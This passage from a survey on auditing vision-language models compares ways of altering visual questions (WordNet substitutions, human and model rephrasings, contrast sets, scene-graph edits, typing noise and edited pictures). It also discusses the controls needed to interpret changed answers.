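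Their In-Subtree Probability is the probability, according to the classifier, that a picture shows something below the term in WordNet. If X is the set of pictures drawn for a term and A the set of ImageNet categories below it, then

ISP = (1/|X|) · Σₓ Σ_c p(c | x), for x in X and c in A

A perfect score is 1. The averages ranged from 0.217 for Latent Diffusion to 0.352 for an open version of unCLIP, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 0.329. A second measure, the Subtree Coverage Score, rewards variety, so a model that always draws a poodle for "dog" scores badly. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored highest on this measure.

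The low scores have several causes. The models apparently did not know "phalanger" (a kind of marsupial) or "oscine" (a songbird), and these are the only clear cases of a missing word. They knew "convertible" and "landing", but in a different sense from the one being tested. In WordNet a convertible can be a sofa bed, so a good picture of an open-topped car may have counted as a failure. That problem is largely the test's fault, because the prompt did not indicate which sense was meant. For "contestant", the models recognised only some of the narrower terms.

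Moskvoretskii, Lobanova and colleagues (2025), in *Do I look like a "cat.n.01" to you?*, addressed this by adding WordNet's definition to some of the prompts, as in "An image of cigar lighter (a lighter for cigars or cigarettes)". They tested newer image generators, and FLUX and Playground ranked highest when people and GPT-4 compared pictures made with definitions. A definition does not always help. For the figurative sense of "landscape", Playground's picture was misleading even with WordNet's definition, "an extensive mental viewpoint", in the prompt. The comparisons rank the generators against each other, so they do not show how many failures a definition prevents.

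For their automatic measures, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each picture matched the term, its hypernyms and its siblings. This method is not limited to ImageNet's categories, but CLIP handles many broad terms poorly.

### Missing knowledge or a rare word?

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, measured this weakness in CLIP and similar encoders by comparing two ways of finding pictures of felines. The direct way scores each picture against the word "feline". The indirect way scores it against narrower names such as "leopard", "lion" and "tiger", and takes the highest score. If an encoder matched pictures to "feline" as accurately as to "leopard", both ways should work about equally well.

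The table shows mean average precision over 820 broader terms from WordNet. An encoder scores 100 if it ranks every correct picture above every incorrect one.

| Encoder | Broad term used directly | Inferred from the narrowest names |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 24.9 | 58.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 32.7 | 74.9 |
| UniCL, trained on web captions | 20.1 | 47.6 |
| UniCL, trained on ImageNet-21K labels | 38.2 | 41.2 |

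The indirect way worked better for 775 of the 820 terms. The encoders could therefore recognise the animals but did not reliably connect them with the broader word. A larger encoder with more training data did not have a smaller gap.

The last two rows suggest that training vocabulary explains much of the gap. The two encoders have the same design, but one was trained on ImageNet-21K, whose labels include many broad categories, and the other on captions, whose writers usually prefer a more specific word. The ImageNet-21K encoder scored 18 points higher on direct recognition, and its gap nearly vanished. The gap shrank partly because this encoder was weaker on the narrowest names, which lowered the indirect method's score. Xu and colleagues also found that the gap tended to be larger for terms that were rarer in captions than their narrower names, with a correlation of 0.43.

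Changing the word while keeping the meaning gives a cleaner comparison. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) replaced category names with their most common synonyms. For example, they replaced "cash machine" with "ATM", which is ten times as frequent in a large collection of web captions. Recognition improved on the same pictures and categories. Synonyms cannot help with every category, though. The model CLIP recognised fewer than 10% of pictures of the night snake, probably because the animal is rare in CLIP's training data under any name.

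Frequency does not explain every failure. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin found only weak correlations between how often a concept appeared in captions and how well a model drew it, at most 0.29 for In-Subtree Probability and close to zero for the better models. Their measure may hide some of the effect, because a very broad term is easy to satisfy even if it is rare. For example, any picture counts as an "entity". *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports dips in accuracy among the most frequent concepts and suggests two reasons: words such as "watch" and "bear" have several meanings, and a broad word such as "dog" covers many different-looking things.

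An auditor who wants to avoid rare words needs to know roughly which names are ordinary. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people usually name things at a middle level of generality, called the basic level. Most people shown a dog say "dog", not "animal" or "terrier". Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, asked two open models to describe the main subject of 28,250 pictures in as few words as possible. Llama 3.2 Vision used the basic-level word in 60% of its descriptions and Molmo in 52%. The method could not recognise synonyms, so the true shares may be higher. These results suggest that questions with everyday names are closer to the models' own usage, though a model can still understand a word it seldom chooses.

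"Animal" is therefore a better first test of the hierarchy than "canine", even though "canine" is closer to "dog" in WordNet. Similarly, "clothes" is a better test than "garment". A model shown a picture of a dog might answer "yes" to "Is there a dog?" but "no" to "Is there a canine?" Asking "Is there an animal?" and, without the picture, "Is a dog a canine?" would then help to find the cause.

| "Is there an animal?" | "Is a dog a canine?" | Likely problem |
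|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model does not know the word "canine" or its relation to "dog" |
| Yes | Yes | The model knows the relation but does not apply it to the picture |
| No | Yes | The model has trouble applying even everyday broader terms to the picture |
| No | No | The model may lack the relation, have trouble applying it, or simply tend to say "no" |

A single set of answers could be due to chance, so the auditor should try several nouns and pictures, including pictures with no animal to catch a model that says "yes" to everything. Adding a definition to the question is less informative for a word like "canine", because any short definition is likely to contain "dog", and the model could then answer correctly without knowing what a canine is.

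## How do database substitutions compare with hand-written, random and model-written changes?

WordNet can supply "animal" as a replacement for "dog", but it can't rephrase "What color is the dog?" as "Can you tell me the dog's color?" People and language models can. A program without a dictionary can still scramble the spelling. These methods differ in cost and in how natural the new questions sound. They also differ in how much an auditor can learn from a changed answer, which depends on knowing exactly what changed in the question and on how many of the new questions are sound.

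### Free rewording by people

For VQA-Rephrasings, Shah and colleagues randomly drew one question for each of 40,504 images in VQAv2's validation set. Annotators saw the question with its correct answer and wrote three new versions that should have the same answer. In a second round, annotators rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 versions (about 1%) for having a different meaning or grammatical errors, and these went back to the first round.

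The models of the time were much less accurate on the new wordings. MUTAN's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 46.9%. Pythia, the basis of the winning entry in the 2018 VQA Challenge, answered all four wordings correctly for only 39.5% of the questions.

Researchers tested BAN on both human rephrasings and database substitutions, which allows a rough comparison. It scored 66.0% on the whole VQAv2 validation set and 55.9% on the human rephrasings, a gap of about 10 points. On VQA P2, its score fell by 1.8 points with synonyms and 0.4 with paraphrases from PPDB. The two tests cover different questions, and VQA P2 excludes words outside the models' vocabulary, which the human annotators were free to use. Unknown words may therefore explain part of the larger drop on the human rephrasings.

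Whitehead and colleagues argue that human rephrasings make poor diagnostic tests. They say annotators who have just read the original question tend to write a longer one, often by adding filler around nearly unchanged wording. Other rephrasings change vocabulary and sentence structure at once, or bring in common-sense knowledge. If the model's answer then changes, the auditor can't tell which edit caused it.

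They give examples of the filler but do not count it. Shah and colleagues report an average of 7.15 words per question in VQA-Rephrasings and 6.32 in VQAv2, a difference of less than one word. "Can you tell me" adds four words, so long filler phrases must be fairly uncommon unless many other rephrasings are shorter than the originals.

Filler can also affect a model's answers, so it is worth testing. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked about an object's colour in eight fixed phrasings. One model, InternVL-26B, named the colour shown in the picture only 55% to 57% of the time when the question began "Can you tell me" or was phrased as an instruction to describe the colour, but more than 76% of the time with the other phrasings. A test that changed only nouns would have missed this difference. The pictures showed objects in unusual colours, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary photographs.

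Shah and colleagues defend free rewording by noting that users will phrase the same query in many ways. This is a good reason to use it to estimate how often a model will fail in practice, even if it can't identify the cause. However, their annotators reworded somebody else's question with the answer in front of them. People asking about a photograph have neither a question to reword nor the answer, so these rephrasings are an imperfect sample of how people ask.

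### Small changes by experts

A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test item, usually with a different right answer from the original. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers wrote such sets for ten datasets. One of these, NLVR2, asks whether a sentence about two photographs is true. One original sentence describes "two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs" face to face in one image. Changing the dogs to cats, the number to three, or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored" makes the sentence false.

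Five annotators wrote almost 1,000 altered items for NLVR2, some with a new sentence and some with a new picture. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 76.4% on the original test to 61.1% on these items. It got every item right, including the original, in 30.1% of the sets. A set contains about two altered items on average, so this is slightly better than the roughly 28% expected from a model with the same two accuracies and independent errors.

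Gardner and colleagues tested people on four text-only datasets to check whether the altered items were simply harder. People scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the altered items than on the originals, while models lost much more on most datasets. Gardner and colleagues report no such check for NLVR2, so some of LXMERT's 15-point loss could come from harder or less clear items.

Gardner and colleagues preferred experts to programs because a replacement rule can rarely determine the new answer. They argue that doing so would usually require a model that can already do the task. WordNet has the same problem because it contains no information about the photograph. They suggest automating the easy changes so that experts can spend their time on those that alter the answer.

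Changing a sentence by hand for NLVR2 took about 30 seconds, and changing a picture took about two minutes. For most of the ten datasets, altering 1,000 items took 17 to 50 hours. Even at 30 seconds each, writing as many questions as VQA P2 contains would take about 300 hours.

### Changes computed from scene graphs

Bitton and colleagues used a program to change GQA questions so that their answers change, and to look up the new answers in GQA's scene graphs. The program recognises six question patterns, which cover about 29,000 validation questions, or 22% of the total. Depending on the pattern, it replaces an object or reverses a relation such as "left". If a question mentions two objects, the program replaces one with something that often appears with the other in GQA's scene graphs. If a question mentions only one object, the program replaces it with a noun with similar wording. The relation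 between the old and new nouns therefore varies, unlike in a test that uses only WordNet siblings.

The table shows the accuracy of two models, in percent, before and after the change.

| Question pattern | LXMERT | MAC |
|---|---|---|
| On which side is the dishwasher? | 94 → 81 | 68 → 57 |
| What color is the cat? | 69 → 62 | 49 → 49 |
| Are there any cats near the boat? | 98 → 79 | 85 → 66 |
| Do you see laptops or cameras? | 95 → 65 | 88 → 53 |
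| Is the boy to the right of the man? (two kinds of change) | 96 → 69 and 93 → 55 | 85 → 44 and 71 → 38 |
| All patterns | 84 → 67 | 65 → 52 |

Accuracy fell most on questions about two objects. The program always reverses the correct answer to yes/no questions, so, as with the antonyms in VQA P2, a model that ignored the new word would have done much worse. In the case where LXMERT fell from 93% to 55%, such a model would have fallen to about 7%.

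People also did worse on the altered questions, by about 4 points, mostly because of errors in the scene graphs. Faulty answer keys could therefore account for about a quarter of LXMERT's 17-point loss. When Bitton and colleagues added 80,000 altered questions to the training data, LXMERT's accuracy on the altered validation questions rose from 67.2% to 77.2%, and MAC's rose from 51.5% to 68.4%. Their accuracy on the original questions fell by about a point or less.

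Writing that many questions by hand would be expensive, while a program can generate them for almost nothing. But someone has to annotate the pictures first, and few collections have annotations as detailed as GQA's.

### Random changes as a control

Random changes are useful mainly as a baseline. If scrambling a few letters lowers accuracy as much as replacing "small" with "tiny", the drop in accuracy after the replacement is weak evidence that the model misunderstands synonyms.

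*Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compared 16 kinds of text change on the same models. One of them, synonym replacement, followed a method called EDA, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, so the comparison includes a simple database substitution. The tasks did not include VQA, but one required models to match photographs with their captions. The table shows how much of their original matching score two models lost. ALBEF had further training on the task, and this version of CLIP had none.

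| Change to the caption | CLIP | ALBEF |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typing errors | 19.1% | 12.4% |
| Synonyms | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| Words swapped at random | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Words deleted at random | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Translated into another language and back | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Rewritten in a formal style | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Typing errors did by far the most damage. Changes to letters and words came in five strengths, unlike rewrites of whole sentences, and these strengths have no common scale, so the exact ratios mean little. More surprisingly, synonyms did slightly more damage than random deletions, even though a synonym should preserve the meaning and a deletion removes information. One likely reason is that some synonyms were bad. In a published example, a "metal bowl strainer" becomes an "alloy bowl strainer". A wrong word can point to a different picture, while a caption missing a word may still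 fit only one.

Qiu and colleagues tried to exclude changes of meaning by measuring how similar the new sentence was to the old one. If the similarity was too low, the program tried again, up to 100 times, before dropping the caption. Chiang and Lee's results suggest that such a filter misses many synonyms that match the wrong sense of the original word.

Random noise can leave the meaning of a question intact if the program that adds it protects the important words. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) altered 1,500 VQA questions by adding typing errors, extra spaces and stray capitals, and by replacing letters with neighbouring keys or with characters that scanners confuse. The program did not change numbers, negations, question words, or words for quantity or direction. In words altered by typing errors, it also kept the first and last letters. One result was "How lnog has ultimate frrisbee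 been an officail spOrt?" Two annotators checked 300 altered questions and found all of them readable and unchanged in meaning.

Wan and Wang also changed the photographs, for example by blurring them, and combined these changes with changes to the questions. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly after every separate change, the models got 26% to 29% wrong under at least one of 400 combinations. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when either the photograph was slightly blurred or the question contained scanning errors, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made. The models failed on fewer than 0.6% of the individual combinations, so the high figure depends on testing each question under 400 of them.

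When Wan and Wang ran the same inputs again, about 90% of the failures recurred, while only 0.3% to 0.6% of the comparable successes turned into failures. The results varied between runs even though the models always chose the most probable word.

These results concern spelling, whereas a database substitution inserts a correctly spelled word. Replacing the same word with an unrelated one is a closer control. Mudrakarta and colleagues did this with nouns such as "tweet" and found that their network usually kept its original answer. An auditor testing synonyms could also try a typing error and an unrelated word in the same position. If all three changes alter the model's answer equally often, the relation recorded in WordNet probably explains little of the effect.

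### Questions written by models

A language model can reword a question as freely as a person can and at a much lower cost, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Whitehead and colleagues rejected one such method, translating a question into another language and back, because it often changed the meaning.

Shah and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained VQA models on questions generated by another model. Without a filter, one model, BUTD, fell from 65.4% to 60.8% accuracy on ordinary VQAv2 questions. When they kept only generated questions that the VQA model answered correctly or that closely resembled the original, accuracy recovered to 65.5%. Such a filter may suit training, but it would spoil a test because it lets through questions the model already gets right.

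#### Filling in a hidden word

Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, altered captions of photographs with RoBERTa, which, like BERT, is a masked language model and can fill in a hidden word. Their program works in four steps:

1. Hide one noun in the caption and collect the ten most probable replacements, then do the same for every other noun.
2. Discard replacements that are not nouns.
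3. Keep new captions whose similarity to the original lies between 0.8 and 0.91, so that the two are related but not too close.
4. Choose the caption that another language model, GPT-2, finds most natural.

In one example, a child with a "remote" in his hand becomes a child with a "toy". The new word suits the sentence, but the program has no information about how the two words are related. "Toy" could be a sibling of "remote", a broader term or neither, and a remote may even be a toy. An auditor could not derive the expected answer to a question from such a replacement.

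Le and colleagues avoid this difficulty by generating a new picture to match each caption. They changed the captions successfully in 98% of cases, but only 70% of the original captions got an acceptable pair of pictures. When annotators chose which of the two captions fitted each picture, they picked the intended one for 79.1% of the pictures made from original captions and 67.3% of those made from altered captions. Some of these mismatches come from the picture generator rather than the choice of noun.

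The mismatches probably exaggerated the weaknesses of the models tested. One model, BridgeTower, had a success rate at finding the right caption for a picture that was 51% lower in relative terms than on real photographs. On the pairs that annotators had matched correctly, it was 41% lower. That second task was also easier because there were fewer captions to choose from, so faulty pairs may not explain the whole difference.

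#### Paraphrasing the whole question

Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-8B, write ten paraphrases of each question in NaturalBench, a dataset of 7,600 questions about photographs. They put all the versions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose answer never changed for 67% of the questions. In one case where it did change, the model answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" When Qwen3-8B translated the questions into 11 other languages instead, 61% kept the same answer throughout.

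The model was right more often when its answer stayed the same under every paraphrase of the question. Its accuracy was 85% on those questions and 78.7% overall, which implies about 66% on the rest. On the 43% of questions whose answers also stayed the same after translation and small changes to the picture, accuracy was 91%. Checking whether an answer changes can therefore help a user decide which answers to trust when no answer key is available, although 15% of the answers that stayed the same under paraphrasing were wrong.

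The one-third figure is less useful as a measure of how well the model handles language. The answer to each question had ten chances to change, and Rosenfeld and colleagues describe no check that the paraphrases kept their meaning. They told Qwen3-8B to write equivalent questions, but some of the changed answers may be correct because the paraphrase changed the question's meaning.

Language models can also make changes that no lexical database supports, such as the subjective questions in VLM-UQBench. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write these at a temperature of 0.7, so repeating the test requires the questions they used, not just the instructions.

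### Strengths and weaknesses

The table compares the methods as these studies used them. The figures for valid questions cannot be used to rank the methods because they come from different checks. Annotators judged meaning and grammar in VQA-Rephrasings, but for the scene graphs they had to give the expected answer.

| Method | Cost | Control over the change | Valid questions | Naturalness | Range of language | Repeatability |
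|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database substitution | Very low once the rules exist | High if the sense is right | Not measured | From "fridge" to "acrodont" | Words and phrases in the database | Exact if the version and rules are fixed |
| Human rephrasing | High: people write and check | Low | 99% accepted at the first check | High | Wide, including sentence structure | Only by reusing the questions |
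| Expert contrast set | High: 30 seconds or more per item | High, chosen by the expert | No check for NLVR2 | High | Wide | Only by reusing the items |
| Scene graph | Low once pictures are annotated | High, and the answer is known | 72% answered as expected, against 77% of originals | Follows fixed patterns | Six question patterns | Exact with a fixed random seed |
| Character noise | Very low | Amount of noise, not meaning | 300 out of 300 | Like careless typing | Spelling, spacing and capitals | Exact with a fixed random seed |
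| Masked language model | Low for text, higher with pictures | Position of the noun, not the relation | 67% of new pictures matched to their captions | Fluent | Nouns only | Exact with the same model and settings |
| Language-model paraphrase | Low | Low, through instructions | Not measured | Fluent | Wide, including translation | Best ensured by saving the questions |

The main strengths of database substitution are control and repeatability, but it loses its advantage in control if the program picks the wrong sense of a word. It is a good way to test whether a model connects "dog" with "animal", provided somebody checks a sample of the questions. Human rephrasings are better for estimating how often ordinary rewording will change a model's answers.

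### Joining a database and a language model

A language model could correct many of the database's mistakes while the database still determines the change. WordNet would supply the new noun, and the language model would confirm the sense of the old one and write the question. A program could then compare the two questions and reject the new one if anything other than the noun and its grammar had changed. The language model could also flag bizarre questions such as "Is the organism smiling?"

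No published VQA test appears to work this way, although Whitehead and colleagues planned in 2020 to combine substitution rules with generated paraphrases. The closest recent example is in robotics, where Wulff and Cangelosi reversed the roles, using a language model to propose the words and databases to check them. For FPCO-Dialog, Ma and colleagues described the permitted relations in their instructions to a language model but did not use a database to enforce them.

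If a language model checks the questions and rejects every one it classifies as strange, it may remove the ones a related model would get wrong. Gardner and colleagues avoided looking at model outputs while writing their contrast sets, because doing so can tailor a test to one model's quirks. An auditor can reduce this risk by using a checker from a different developer than the tested model's and having people review some of the rejected questions.

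There also seems to be no direct comparison of all these methods on one VQA model, but part of one would be easy to run. VQA-Rephrasings and VQA P2 both start from VQAv2's validation questions, and VQA-Rephrasings covers 19% of them. If the overlap is random, about 6,800 of the altered questions in VQA P2 come from an original that people have also rephrased. Running a current model on the altered and rephrased versions, with a typing error in the original as a control, would show how much each kind of change matters for the same questions.

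## What can such a test establish about robustness?

ViLT failed on one question when it described a zebra that was not in the picture as "black and white". An auditor would need many valid questions to conclude that ViLT handles sibling nouns badly, and would need to test far more than one-word changes to conclude that a model is robust in general. The table lists the possible conclusions from weakest to strongest.

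| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model failed on this question | A valid question, a known expected answer, and a few repeats if the model's answers vary |
| The model fails at a certain rate on a certain kind of change | A random sample from a defined set of pairs, without the invalid ones |
| One model is more robust than another | The same valid pairs and the same scoring for both models |
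| A certain word or concept causes the failures | Controls for other causes, and several words and pictures |
| The model is robust in general | Many kinds of change to questions and pictures, including kinds that real users produce |

A failure rate applies only to the set the auditor sampled from. A rate measured on yes/no questions with sibling nouns in VQAv2 may not hold for open questions or for other photographs. Even if a model passes all 300 of 300 independent, randomly drawn pairs, its true failure rate on pairs of that kind could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

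### How invalid questions inflate a failure rate

Suppose a model changes its answer in 20 of 100 synonym pairs, but 30 of the substitutions are invalid, for example because the new word has the wrong sense. If 15 of the changes occur in the invalid pairs, the other 5 occur in the 70 valid pairs, so the failure rate on valid questions is about 7%, not 20%.

Let *r* be the share of all pairs with a changed answer, *q* the share of pairs that are invalid, and *c* the share of invalid pairs with a changed answer. Then

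failure rate on valid pairs = (r − q · c) / (1 − q)

An invalid share of 30% is not extreme for a program that ignores word senses. Chiang and Lee judged that about three quarters of one attack's WordNet swaps used the wrong sense of the word, although that attack was designed to find words that would mislead a classifier.

The correction depends heavily on *c*. If a third of the invalid pairs changed the answer, the failure rate on valid pairs would be 14%. If a fifth did, it would be 20%, the same as the raw rate. The share of invalid pairs matters just as much, and a small audit estimates it imprecisely. If an auditor inspects 100 random pairs from a large test and finds 30 invalid, the true share could be from about 21% to 39%. With *r* and *c* as in the example, the corrected failure rate could be from 1% to 12%.

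It is therefore better to inspect every pair in which the answer changed, plus a random sample of the rest. The first check gives the number of real failures directly, and the second is needed only to estimate the number of valid pairs. Reviewers should not see the model's answers, because they may judge a question more harshly if they know the model changed its answer.

### Comparing two models

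Invalid questions can also hide a difference between models. Suppose one model changes its answer in 50% of the invalid pairs and 7% of the valid ones, while another does so in 20% of both. If 30% of the pairs are invalid, both models have a raw rate of about 20%, although the second fails nearly three times as often on valid questions. The first model's raw rate is as high as the second's because it changes its answer more often when a word is wrong, as an attentive reader would.

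A comparison of models also needs one measure and one set of questions, because changing them can reverse the ranking. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that, on one collection of chest X-rays, MedGemma-27B changed its answer more often than MedGemma-4B when a question was rephrased (10.6% against 6.7%). On the questions about whether a finding was present, it changed its answer only about half as often as MedGemma-4B. The two comparisons probably use different measures.

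Database substitutions have an advantage here, because no model under test writes the questions. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that the effect of adding modifiers to questions depended on which model had added them. GPT-4o's results did not change significantly on questions it had modified itself.

### What else could have changed the answer?

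If replacing "shirts" with "camise" changes a model's answer, the model may not know how the two words are related. But the answer may also change because "camise" is rare or because the model splits it into fragments. The table gives a control for each of these other possible causes.

| Rival cause | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The new word is rare | "Camise" for "shirts" | A replacement about as common as the original word |
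| The model splits the new word into tokens | "Felicitous" for "happy" | The original word, split in a similar way |
| The wording is odd | "Is the organism smiling?" | People's answers to the same question |
| The length changes | "Canis familiaris" for "dog" | A harmless extra word in the original question |
| The model's answers vary between runs | Any | The original question, asked again |

Word-level adversarial attacks tend to replace words with rarer ones. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports this for all the attacks and datasets it compares, usually with a large difference in frequency. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that replacements chosen by people were also rarer than the original words, but by a smaller margin than those chosen by four automatic attacks.

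White and Arase (2026) show in *FreqBLiMP* how to control for rarity. They generated pairs of an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence, such as "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" and "Andrea isn't responded by Irene", using frequent, rare and very rare words. Most of the additional words came from Open English Wordnet. They measured frequency on the Zipf scale, where each point is a tenfold difference and 3 is about one occurrence per million words. They looked up the exact form used in the sentence, because "walks" and "walking" can differ in frequency. An auditor could measure frequency the same way and accept only replacements within, say, half a point of the original word.

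White and Arase found that seven language models preferred the acceptable sentence only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points less often with very rare words than with frequent ones. The drop was larger when a model had to know something about the particular word, such as whether a verb can be made passive. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), which tests whether models use rare words correctly, reports that performance falls sharply from frequent to rare words. Neither test involves pictures, but the answer to a counterfactual question depends on what the new word means, so rarity probably matters more there than White and Arase's average suggests.

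**Splitting.** Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) scored how badly each model's tokens split the words in its input. By their best measure, inputs that a model got wrong had significantly worse scores than those it got right in 17 of 28 model-task combinations. They call splitting a weak cause of errors and claim only a correlation.

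The paper's own example shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of tokenization. Phi-3.5-mini had to judge what follows from a sentence about ostriches putting their heads into the sand to avoid the wind. It rejected the conclusion that ostriches "bury" their heads but accepted that they "hide" them. The model's tokenizer splits "bury" but not "hide". However, "hide" also fits better with avoiding the wind, so the difference in meaning could explain the result.

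Splitting the same text in different ways gives cleaner evidence. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split whole inputs at random in *Broken Tokens?*. Over 20 benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. Splitting a single word should reduce performance much less. With an open model, an auditor can test this directly by splitting "shirts" into fragments in the original question. If the answer stays the same, splitting probably doesn't explain the effect of "camise".

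A small change can also cause an error without splitting a word into several tokens. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that replacing "week" with "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week caused 6 of 14 models to answer incorrectly, although each word is a single token.

The type of control also matters. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) explains that deleting a word leaves the other tokens intact, while altering one letter changes how the model splits the word into tokens. A typing error therefore controls for spelling and token splitting together.

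If odd wording also changes people's answers, the question is at fault. But people may know a word that the model doesn't, so their answers can't show whether the model doesn't know the word or fails to apply it to the picture. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) solved a similar problem. They gave 15 models the same questions as text, as a picture of the text and as a mixture of the two, and checked whether the answers agreed. Because a model might misread the picture, they also scored only the questions it had transcribed correctly. This raised consistency by at most 1.6 percentage points, so misreading explained little of the disagreement.

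The equivalent here would be to ask the model first, without a picture, whether a camise is a shirt, and then score only the pairs whose words it classifies correctly. The resulting failure rate would apply only to those words.

Tests need to repeat the original question because a model's answers to the same input can vary by much more than a few per cent. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose driving actions from images. One hosted model changed its answer 79% of the time when it was given the same image again, and 77% of the time when it was given a blank image instead. Without the repeats, the 77% would have looked like strong evidence that the model used the picture.

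Blank images made no difference to another model's decisions when its replies were readable. It seemed to react to them only because 54 of its 144 replies to blank images were unreadable.

If the effect persists under these controls, the auditor can attribute the failure to the new word. The auditor can attribute it to a concept only if the failure also recurs with other words for the same category and with other pictures.

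### Why invariance tests need directional tests

A model that ignores the changed word passes every invariance test. It answers "Is there a small dog?" and "Is there a tiny dog?" identically, but it would also give the same answer for "huge", which a directional test would detect. A model that changes its answer at every new word could do well on directional tests but fail the invariance tests.

Training that reduces one of these faults can increase the other. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked it by replacing words with synonyms, which should leave the judgement unchanged, and with WordNet antonyms, which should usually reverse it. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

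| Training | Synonyms wrongly changed the answer | Antonyms wrongly left it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| With synonym swaps | 11% | 63% |
| With synonym and antonym swaps | 26% | 34% |

Training with synonym swaps made BERT look far more robust on synonyms but somewhat worse on antonyms. The synonym and antonym results are not comparable, because the synonym attack could change many words and the antonym attack could change only one.

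The "synonyms" were also close neighbours in a word embedding, and Chiang and Lee counted few true synonyms among such neighbours. The training may therefore have taught BERT to ignore some differences that matter. An auditor who reports only invariance scores would reward a developer for training a model this way.

### Changing the picture as well

Even a model that passes both kinds of test may not have used the picture. It could answer "yes" about the open window and "no" about the closed one because windows are usually open in the photographs it was trained on. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, and four leading models from late 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Lucky guesses presumably account for part of the remaining accuracy.

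GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so an auditor who removes an image should not tell the model.

Another test is to show the model the wrong picture. When Sadanandan and Behzadan substituted another patient's X-ray, MedGemma-27B changed its answer to 19.6% of the questions and MedGemma-4B to 30.8%. The right answer is often the same for both patients, so even a perfect model would not change every answer. A deliberate edit avoids this uncertainty because the researcher knows what the new answer should be.

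Visual CounterFact, the dataset from *Pixels Versus Priors*, contains such edits. For the colour questions, the researchers collected pictures of objects with a typical colour, such as a red strawberry on a white background, and changed the colour to an unlikely one, such as blue. For the size questions, they paired objects whose real sizes differ at least tenfold and reversed their order of size. The dataset has 575 original and 575 altered pictures for colour, and 877 of each for size.

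The researchers also varied the question, asking "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" The answer to both is "red" for the original picture. For the altered one, the first answer should be "blue" and the second should still be "red". The table shows the percentage of correct answers about colour from three models, each with about 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Original picture, "this" | Original picture, "most" | Altered picture, "this" | Altered picture, "most" |
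|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1 | 84.2 | 81.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8 | 84.5 | 82.6 | 43.3 |

With only the original pictures, the models appear to handle questions about both "this" strawberry and "most" strawberries well. With the altered pictures, they still named the visible colour correctly but often said most strawberries were that colour too. A model that answered from memory alone would have failed on the "this" questions. The error therefore appears only when an altered picture is paired with a "most" question. The drop was even larger for size, where Qwen2-VL fell from 96.6% to 23.2% on the "most" questions.

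The models are small and date from 2024 and early 2025, and the pictures show isolated objects on white backgrounds, unlike ordinary photographs. The researchers also used LLaVA-Next to identify unlikely colours, so the pictures are not neutral between the three models.

High scores on "this" questions do not mean that models always answer from the picture. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary pictures with versions that break an expectation, such as a bird with an unusual number of wings. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the ordinary pictures, which check whether the model can answer that type of question at all, and 46.7% on the altered ones. But unlike Visual CounterFact's questions, the prompts drew attention to the usual fact before asking about the picture.

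An edit to a picture needs a control, just as a new word does. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) studied pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. In ten of eleven open models, turning the unexpected object grey weakened the preference for the answer that matched the picture more than turning everything else grey did. Turning an equally large area elsewhere grey had almost no effect, so the weakening came from changing the object, not from the size of the edit.

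They also showed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon only part of each picture. The models still gave the picture's answer 83% to 91% of the time when shown the object alone, and 30% to 51% of the time when shown a random crop of the same size. Vankadaru and DuTell tested three older models on yes/no questions about natural photographs, and there the object mattered no more than the rest of the picture.

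Finally, the conflict between word and picture should be tested in both directions. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) points out that a test in one direction cannot distinguish a model that follows the text from one that always prefers the same concept. To reverse the zebra question, an auditor could show ViLT a zebra and ask about the colour of the horse. ViLT would be following the words if it answered "brown", but if it answered "black and white" again, it might just favour that answer.

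### Understanding or familiarity?

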